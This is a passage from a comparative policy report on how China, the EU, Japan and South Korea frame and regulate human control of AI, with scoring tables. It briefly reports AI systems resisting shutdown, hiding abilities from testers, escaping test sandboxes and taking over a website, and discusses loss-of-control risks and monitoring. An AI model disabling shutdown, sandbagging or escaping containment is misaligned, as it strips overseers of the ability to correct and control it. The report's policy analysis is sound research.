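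The word 可控 ("controllable") has an even broader meaning. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a state research academy's report on AI risk, highlights the Initiative's call to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. In Chinese industrial policy, though, the set phrase 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") describes technology that no foreign supplier can cut off. An official who promises controllable AI could therefore mean preventing models from going rogue, suppressing forbidden opinions, keeping companies obedient or withstanding an American embargo.

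In Chinese texts, control of AI can mean control of an advanced AI system, the content that AI produces, or the firms that sell it, so readers need to identify which of these each text covers. One rule can cover more than one. For instance, a requirement to register a chatbot controls a firm in order to control content.

### What China tells its own economy

At home, economic planners prefer to write about people and machines working together. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" opinions, a plan to put AI into industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. Its goal is an economy and society based on 人机协同 ("human–machine collaboration"), a phrase already used in the 2017 national AI plan. In a heading on social governance, the State Council goes further and promises a new picture of 人机共生 ("human–machine symbiosis").

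The opinions call for devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The passage on safety has no such targets. It mentions opaque models, hallucinations (confident false output) and algorithmic discrimination, but not AI that escapes its operators. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes the policy as a "development flywheel" in which innovation brings applications and applications bring more innovation, and recommends embedding a "safety core" in it.

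In its recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), the Communist Party's Central Committee called for fully implementing AI Plus, seizing the "commanding heights" (制高点) of industrial AI applications, and improving AI laws, ethical rules and standards for use. The phrase "commanding heights" refers to competition with rivals, so China uses its own language of national dominance alongside that of collaboration.

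The term 人机协同 (human-machine coordination) has little philosophical meaning. Chinese regulators also use 协同, "working in coordination", for fleets of warehouse robots. "Symbiosis" is a stronger word, but it appears above a passage about running cities with smarter equipment. Yicai's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a business news item, links to a July editorial that does use coexistence wording, but there it is a newspaper, not a regulator, asking how humans and machines can live in harmony (人类与机器如何和谐共处).

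### What China tells its regulators

The most detailed Chinese writing on losing control of AI is in a series of safety frameworks published by a standards committee called TC260. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, guides the series.

The scenario has become more alarming with each edition. The first edition, in September 2024, said nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Framework 2.0, released a year later, added a sudden leap in intelligence before the AI seeks power. It also added a principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trusted application, preventing loss of control"). According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence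 Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control.

Framework 2.0 recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. An appendix asks for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final say. The framework's recommendations elsewhere are much less substantial. For open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, it offers little more than advice to assess inherited flaws better, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. They also stress that the framework is not binding.

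TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has replaced it. Its preface no longer treats the problem as entirely in the future. It says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction outrun human foresight and control. A box describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of test environments into real systems. The breakouts closely resemble the American break-ins of that summer.

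This document contains both supremacy and coexistence wording, two pages apart. The preface lists human-machine collaboration (人机协同) among the features of today's intelligent technologies. Principle 1.5 demands that AI always remain under human control, in the same Chinese words as the 2023 Initiative. The drafters evidently saw no conflict, and there need not be one, since they also call AI a "technical tool" (技术工具) for raising productivity, and people can work with a tool while keeping control of it. The framework is clearer about its priorities than about the relationship between humans and AI. Its opening principles make innovation the "first task" (第一要务).

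### The binding rules

China's rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) took effect in August 2023. If a company offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, it must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC. Regulators can order the company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. The assessment mostly covers output, so the rules control content more than they license powerful AI. TC260's technical requirements of 2024 list 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and set a pass rate of at least 90% for a sample of answers. The rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer could run a dangerous model inside its own laboratory without registering it. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers a model's internal use.

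The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also govern content. Providers must give AI-generated material both a label that people can notice and one in the file's metadata. These labels help viewers recognise fakes but do not restrain the models that generate them. The CAC enforces the rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agency sanctioned apps for violations that year, including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator.

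The AI provision in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which has applied since January 2026, is the weakest of these rules even though it is in a statute. It provides for state support of AI research and computing infrastructure, better ethical norms, and stronger risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. It places no duties on developers and doesn't by itself control AI systems, content or firms, though regulators might cite it as a basis for later rules on advanced AI.

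The rules on human-like companion services are more unusual. The CAC published a draft in the last days of 2025, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw as a significant move beyond content control towards wider social risks. Five agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and it took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version softened several of the draft's requirements but became stricter on children, requiring parental consent for those under 14 and banning virtual partners for all minors. Providers must send a reminder to users who have chatted for more than two hours, and may not obstruct users who want to leave. According to a University of Cologne analysis, providers must also carry out a security assessment when they launch a service, make major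 technical changes, or pass a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

These rules control firms to protect users from dependence and manipulation. A chatbot that persuades a lonely teenager not to log off is dangerous in a different way from a model that resists shutdown. The planners promise symbiosis, but the one binding Chinese rule on relationships between people and AI restricts those relationships.

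On 8 May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies issued opinions on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers the first systematic Chinese policy on them. The opinions say that developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. These provisions directly concern human control of advanced AI, but the opinions are policy guidance and lack the penalties in the companion rules. In October, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering the deployment of restricted models overseas, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). These would control firms and the flow of technology, regardless of whether anyone can control the models.

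### Who tests for dangerous abilities

None of the Chinese rules described above requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities such as helping to build weapons, deceiving testers or escaping shutdown. Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments, The Straits Times reports, but leave that choice to the company.

Some AI testing in China is not legally required. Concordia AI runs its own risk monitoring platform. Headlines in its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold. *AI Safety in China #19* reports that leading institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association, a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, around the Paris summit in 2025. As far as the published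 rules show, neither organisation can stop a release because of a bad test result.

In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, also quoted there, said that under Framework 3.0 companies are meant to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks. Some testing of Chinese models has taken place abroad. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, a finding that would also have been useful to Chinese regulators.

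### Real concern or diplomacy

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. MIRI is an American research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, so it has reason to hope that China does. The paper's strongest evidence is Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026, where he called for constantly refining measures "to forestall loss of control". He said this required laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0, published two months later, repeats the list almost word for word.

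That copying shows that a leader's wording can reach technical guidance quickly, though quoting Xi is easy and prudent for any official. The place of publication is better evidence that China's talk of losing control is not meant only for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer note that the CAC released Framework 2.0 during China's own cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. At the UN, China promoted a fairly vague plan for spreading AI. If the talk were only for foreigners, one would expect China to have saved it for the UN. The 2025 Action Plan is further evidence, since it was written for foreign governments and omits the phrase.

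Chinese guidance also tends to become binding. TC260 drafted a list of technical standards four months after the first framework, and was recruiting organisations to write a standard for grading risks ten days after the second. Content labelling became binding first, but the circuit breakers are still advice. Sheehan and Singer regard control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change.

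Xi launched the Initiative before an audience of partner governments, and it lists grievances against American policy. Both facts suggest a diplomatic purpose. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu argues that such texts are globalist in rhetoric but serve to legitimise China's state-led model and help China write the rules. Davutoğlu uses the Initiative's name for a document of July 2025, when China published the Action Plan, but the argument applies to both. Even supporters of Framework 2.0 made a diplomatic case for it, with one expert telling China Daily that China was "further aligning with international norms".

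In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier development in cooperation with China. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Later that month, Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control. An analyst quoted in *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) said that Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't pause on terms set by American firms.

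A government can sincerely want human control of AI and still suspect a proposal that would freeze its rival's lead. China's domestic record raises more doubt about its commitment. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT has ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority because it would be very severe but seemed unlikely soon. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on LessWrong, argues that American leaders won't take Li Qiang's speeches seriously until China passes binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53. That standard is reasonable, though the United States has no such federal law either.

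Another reading is that China's leaders sincerely want AI under human control, but mean control by the party. Sheehan and Singer describe the fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A ruling party that insists on directing newspapers, companies and the army is unlikely to exempt AI that is smarter than its officials. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. He was worried about American models attacking China's infrastructure. On this reading, leaders addressed political content first because it was the danger they already knew.

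The Initiative's wording can't have produced the generative AI rules, which took effect two months earlier and extend an older system of internet control. Official talk about human control more plausibly influenced the opinions on agents, which came after three years of such talk and put users in charge of final decisions. But autonomous agents had also become popular by then, and Chinese bodies had been issuing warnings about them, so a government that used different language might have written much the same guidance.

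### Framing and score

China's diplomatic and safety texts use the human supremacy framing more consistently than any White House text does. Its economic plans add a mild coexistence framing, and "people-centered" phrases add some stewardship framing. The score depends on what counts as control, since the first three rows of the table concern advanced AI and the rest concern content or firms.

| Commitment | What it controls | Specific duty? | Named party? | Legal force? | Date, budget or threshold? | Consequence? | Score |
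|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opinions, control: detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Advanced AI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Framework 3.0, evaluation: companies assess themselves and third parties verify | Advanced AI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Framework 3.0, oversight: regulators make spot checks | Advanced AI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Companion rules, control: no virtual partners for minors | Firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
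| Companion rules, evaluation: security assessment | Firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Generative AI rules, oversight: assessment and registration | Content and firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

China therefore scores 2 on each of control, evaluation and oversight of advanced AI. A coder who counted any binding rule about AI would give it 5 on all three. That coder would also rank a ban on virtual girlfriends for teenagers above a circuit breaker for a model that escapes human control. Oversight is the closest call, because developers of China's best public chatbots have to register, and the regulator that already holds their filings could start asking about other dangers. A stricter coder might take a point off the score for the agent opinions, because "improve your ability" is a weak duty.

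The American accord also scored 2 on all three, although the White House wrote about winning and Beijing about human control. The American accord relies on six companies' promises to monitor themselves, whereas the Chinese guidance sets out what the state expects of companies. The Chinese score could rise quickly if regulators turn that guidance into rules. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, and several groups of scholars have already drafted model laws.

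## European Union: human-centric AI written into law

The European Union already has the kind of general AI law that Chinese scholars are still drafting. Its AI Act binds any company that sells AI systems in the 27 member states. Article 1, as copied in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), uses stewardship wording, listing the promotion of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as one of the law's purposes. European officials used those words for five years before the Act entered into force, so the EU is the best case so far for the view that wording shapes commitments. EU legislators have since kept the wording but postponed many of the Act's duties.

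### From ethics guidelines to Article 1

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, called for "human-centric" AI, meaning AI that serves humanity and the common good, and listed seven requirements, starting with human agency and oversight. The preamble to the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls these "non-binding ethical principles", so a company that ignored them risked embarrassment but no legal penalty.

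The Commission then decided to legislate. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, Smuha links this change to some companies' worries about legal certainty. European Sources Online lists the votes that followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2019 | The expert group publishes its guidelines |
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission sketches a future law in a White Paper |
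| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, including Article 14 on human oversight |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, which adds "human-centric and trustworthy" to Article 1 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach an informal deal |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then Council, formally approve it |
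| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

Article 14 clearly draws on the guidelines. In their checklist, the experts asked developers whether they had provided a stop button or some other way to abort an operation safely, and Article 14 refers to "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The guidelines also described a "human-in-command" approach, in which people can decide not to use a system in a particular situation or override its decision. Article 14 gives overseers both abilities in much the same words, and the preamble credits the expert group by name. This is what one would expect if framing shapes commitments.

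European law gave people control over machines long before EU officials used the term "human-centric". The EU's 2016 data protection regulation lets people demand human intervention in some fully automated decisions, and a 1995 directive had a similar rule. Most industrial machines sold in Europe have needed an emergency stop for decades. The Commission might therefore have chosen product safety law and a stop button for AI even if it had never appointed an expert group.

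The United States also endorsed "trustworthy AI" when it backed the OECD's principles in May 2019, a month after the European guidelines, but Congress has passed no comparable law since. So the guidelines probably influenced the content of Article 14 more than the decision to pass a binding law. They explain the rules on the most capable models even less. The 2021 proposal had no such rules, and legislators added them during the negotiations, as ChatGPT became famous.

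### How Article 14 works

Suppose a company sells a supermarket chain software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended this summer, works with several other articles.

1. The company checks whether its system is "high-risk". The Act lists eight sensitive areas, among them employment, education, law enforcement and migration. Systems also qualify if they are safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside check. A listed system escapes if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. Ranking applicants doesn't escape.
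2. The company designs the software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It builds safeguards into the product where that is technically feasible, tells the buyer which safeguards to put in place, or does both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.
3. The product must let the recruiter do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate": understand its limits and monitor it, remain aware of the temptation to trust it too much, interpret its rankings correctly, ignore or reverse them, and stop it safely.
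4. The supermarket picks the recruiter. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, explains that Article 26 requires the buyer to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
5. If the company breaks these rules, it faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, under the penalty rules in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*. Smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts.

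When a system uses faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for the police, border guards and asylum authorities, whose mistaken matches can lead to someone being detained.

Legislators tied these requirements to how people use a system rather than how capable it is. A simple program that ranks CVs needs a stop button, while a much more capable model that has not left its developer's laboratory does not. In a set of answers, the European Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act.

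### Do human overseers catch the machine's mistakes?

The main objection to Article 14 is that people who supervise a machine often just agree with it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the law for relying on oversight "when there is no evidence that it actually works".

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested how far experts defer to AI. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and classify each on a standard scale for breast cancer screening. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

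| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by having a doctor oversee it. The radiologists had the training and authority to disagree, and they faced no penalty for doing so. But the study was small, with only five people in the most experienced group, and it didn't measure how the same readers would have done without any suggestions. Hospitals would also soon stop using a real product that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans.

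Other overseers lack the means to intervene. A recruiter with one afternoon to review 2,000 applications can't check the system's ranking, even if the override button is clearly labelled. Gaube and colleagues' warning about an illusion of control applies directly to this recruiter.

Defenders of the law can reply that its drafters knew about these problems. Article 14 names automation bias and treats oversight as a backstop for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management, have been applied. The mammography results also give some support to the rule on competent overseers, since the very experienced radiologists resisted bad advice more than twice as often as the beginners. Regulators are also working on oversight methods. The contents of the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, include an item on "forced error",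 which presumably means deliberate mistakes that keep overseers alert. Airports do something similar when they show fake weapons on baggage scanner screens.

This answers the claim that there is no evidence, but the law still has a gap. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness does little to reduce it. Article 14 does not require providers to measure how many planted errors their overseers catch. Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), proposed requiring public bodies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. That would be a much better rule, and the EU could add it through technical standards without reopening the Act.

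### Duties on the most capable models

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and sets stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing because of its abilities or impact. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, treats computing power as one rough approximation of ability and provides for the threshold to change. The threshold will have to change because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

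activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out what the developers of these models must do. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". A further duty covers the security of the model against theft and attack.

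The Act doesn't mention losing control of a model in that list. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) again lists "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as an objective. Developers can choose to follow the Code as one way to comply with the Act, according to a statement by the Code's chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must comply with Article 55 in some other way.

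According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code defines loss of control as people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources, such as deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

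A signatory works out how its model might escape control, then tests for the relevant abilities and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and reassesses, and it may not go ahead until the risk is acceptable. Neither the American accord nor the Chinese frameworks contain a comparable restriction. Its weakness is that the developer decides what counts as acceptable, though it has to give the AI Office its reasons.

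The Code is also more precise about incidents than the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Code's Commitment 9, under which signatories track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life. A first report is due within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of its developer's systems.

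### What applies today

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
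| New bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These dates slightly overstate the law's reach. If a company puts one unit of its hiring software on the market by 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that model for years without a stop button, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

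The Omnibus also removed most AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. It relaxed the duty to train staff too, so companies must now support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This is awkward because the Act depends on competent overseers.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since this August. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which CAISI, the American testing centre, cannot do.

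The summer's break-ins are the first test of the Act. In September the Commission was investigating a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website. OpenAI had sent the Commission a report on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The company had filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

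In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is the language of human supremacy, and it came more than a year after the duties she was enforcing. The law has stayed the same, but the incidents seem to have changed the vocabulary.

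Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies could point to a clause that exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could open this month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in yearly sales would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

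### Competitiveness came before the delay

The Commission's leaders had begun talking about AI differently most of a year before it proposed the Omnibus. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the AI race was far from over and that Europe could still lead. On 9 April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which aims to make Europe a global leader in AI through huge computing centres called gigafactories, better access to data, and simpler rules. This is a milder version of the national dominance framing. The older language survived alongside it, and the law firm Reed Smith, in *Get your AI Act together*, still described the plan as fostering "trustworthy, human-centric AI".

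Sovereignty became more prominent that autumn. In October 2025 the Commission's Apply AI Strategy encouraged public bodies to prefer European AI. On 18 November, leaders held a summit in Berlin on European digital sovereignty, and the Commission proposed the Omnibus the next day. Consistent with Tran's warning, "control" in this debate mostly means Europe's hold over its own chips, data and cloud services.

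The new framing appeared before the duties changed, seven months before the proposal and fifteen before the final law. The Commission presented the proposal as bringing the Act into line with the "innovation friendly implementation" promised in the Action Plan. The emphasis changed, but legislators kept the old phrase, so the change is not visible in the Act's official purpose. The Omnibus repeats "human-centric and trustworthy" in its first recital, even though it postpones Article 14.

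The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that would check them. Both problems were real, and even a government with no interest in competitiveness might have hesitated to enforce a rule before the standards for meeting it were written. But late standards don't explain why legislators softened the training duty. The new priorities seem a more likely reason for that change.

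The competitiveness framing didn't shape every change either. Legislators added bans and gave the AI Office wider powers over AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. Its officials can now enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its records and seal its offices. They can also make a company's promises binding, a power missing from the White House accord. Legislators left unchanged the duties on the most capable models, which fall mostly on American companies.

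### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU and best known for its human rights court. It adopted a convention on AI in May 2024, days before EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. The convention's principles include human dignity, individual autonomy and oversight, much like the EU's, and it binds any state that ratifies it. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign it in September 2024.

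The convention's duties are far looser. Each country must ensure that "adequate" transparency and oversight requirements are in place, but decides for itself what is adequate. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Countries must also address the risks from other companies, but can choose how. They need not apply the convention to national security. It sets no computing thresholds or fines. Countries report to a conference of the parties, where other countries can question them. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention has high obligation but little precision or delegation, which may be why the United States could sign it without planning to change much.

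### Framing and score

The EU's texts mainly use the stewardship framing, but their operative provisions also reflect human supremacy. The AI Act's preamble describes AI as a tool for people, and the Act's stop button provision puts humans in command as plainly as anything in Chinese guidance. National dominance has become a second theme since 2025. The coexistence framing hardly appears.

| Commitment | Specific duty? | Named party? | Legal force? | Date, budget or threshold? | Consequence? | Applies today? | Score |
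|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, control: build in ways to override and stop high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Article 55, control: mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control under the Code | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Article 55, evaluation: test models, including adversarial tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Article 55, oversight: report serious incidents to the AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
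| Council of Europe convention, oversight: ensure adequate requirements | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only for states bound by it | 2 |

For the most capable models, where comparison with the United States and China is fair, the EU scores 4 for control and 5 for evaluation and oversight. Article 14 gets full marks, but a coder who counted only duties that already apply would give it zero until December 2027. Like California's SB 53, Article 55 loses a point on control because each developer sets its own limits. A strict coder might also deduct a point for incident reporting until the Commission settles what "serious" means.

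## Japan and South Korea: people and AI working together under two different laws

Japan and South Korea have a reputation for welcoming robots as companions, so the coexistence framing is more likely to appear there than in Europe. In its current AI plan, Japan promises a society in which people and AI collaborate. South Korea drafted something similar in 2007, but its newer texts mostly use stewardship language. Both governments call their approach "human-centered", but South Korea can fine companies that defy its AI law, while Japan's law has no penalties.

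### Japan: from tool to collaborator

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for the society it hopes to build with data and AI. The Cabinet adopted the idea in a science and technology plan in January 2016. The government counts hunting, farming, industrial and information societies as versions 1.0 to 4.0. Officials define Society 5.0 as a "human-centered society" that combines economic growth with solutions to social problems. In their standard illustration, sensors collect data, AI analyses it better than people could, and the results come back as advice to people or instructions to robots. This is a stewardship framing because people mostly receive services, and it leaves open who is in charge when the AI's analysis is better.

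The *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* followed in March 2019. The first of its seven principles is that AI must not infringe basic human rights. The document warns against depending too heavily on AI or using it to control people's behaviour, and expresses the hope that people will live richer lives by using AI "as a tool". The framing is again stewardship, though the word "tool" also implies a little human supremacy.

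The coexistence label fits *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) much better. The plan, which updated the first one in July after only seven months, repeatedly mentions "a society where humans and AI collaborate", and one of its four policy pillars is "Collaborate with AI". It describes AI as changing from a tool for drafting documents into "an entity capable of undertaking decision-making and execution". Officials want to explore how humans and AI can "build trust under an appropriate division of roles". They will also study an economy in which AI agents do business with each other.

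The same plan upholds "a human-centered AI society in which individual dignity is respected" and wants people to keep responsibility for decisions. A footnote gives three ideas of what that responsibility could mean:

- Human in the loop: people take part directly in the AI's work.
- Human on the loop: people design and monitor the process, and the AI does the work.
- Human in the lead: people "control AI as a tool" and keep the initiative.

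The plan is about collaboration, but one of its footnotes includes the phrase "human in the lead", which is a supremacy framing. The government says all three ideas are still under discussion, so it has not settled how people and AI should relate to each other. It also intends to re-examine the 2019 principles for a society built around AI.

Japan's best-known AI slogan, "the most AI-friendly country in the world", refers to friendliness towards developers and investors, not coexistence between people and AI. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, a government summary of the AI law, explains the slogan as meaning the friendliest country in which "to develop and utilize AI".

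### South Korea: from robot friend to means of growth

In 2007 South Korea's industry ministry asked a committee, whose members included a science-fiction writer, to draft a robot ethics charter. The first article set the goal of 공존공영 ("coexistence and co-prosperity") between humans and robots, under human-centred rules. Another article described the robot as a friend, helper and companion that obeys human orders and must not hurt people. Owners had to respect the robot as a friend and not abuse it.

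This is the purest coexistence text from either country, though the robot it describes as a friend must still follow orders. The government never adopted it. A 2008 law on intelligent robots provided for an official charter, but defined it as a code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use robots, so the robot would have no duties of its own.

The South Korean science ministry's AI ethics standards of December 2020 are much less sentimental and plainly fit the stewardship framing. Their goal is 인간성을 위한 인공지능 ("AI for humanity"), and their principles are human dignity, the common good and using technology for its proper purpose. The explanatory notes describe AI as a means for people, but reject selfishness by humans as a species. They also specify that the standards don't treat AI as an independent person.

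South Korea's current national plan, the *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* ("Republic of Korea AI Action Plan", 2026), calls AI a "core means" (핵심 수단) of growth and a better quality of life. It aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, a modest version of national dominance. It also promises an "AI basic society" (AI기본사회), in which everyone shares the benefits. The strategy committee approved the plan in February, with 99 tasks for ministries and 326 policy recommendations, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026). The committee aims for first place by 2030 in "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that AI controls.

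President Lee Jae Myung likewise invoked "human-centered values" and a fair division of the gains in his *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to business leaders in July 2026. Describing South Korea's current policy as coexistence would mean relying on a draft that is nearly twenty years old.

### Japan's law: a duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) gives the law's purpose as improving citizens' lives and developing the economy. The Act doesn't mention collaboration between humans and AI or require anyone to be able to stop an AI system.

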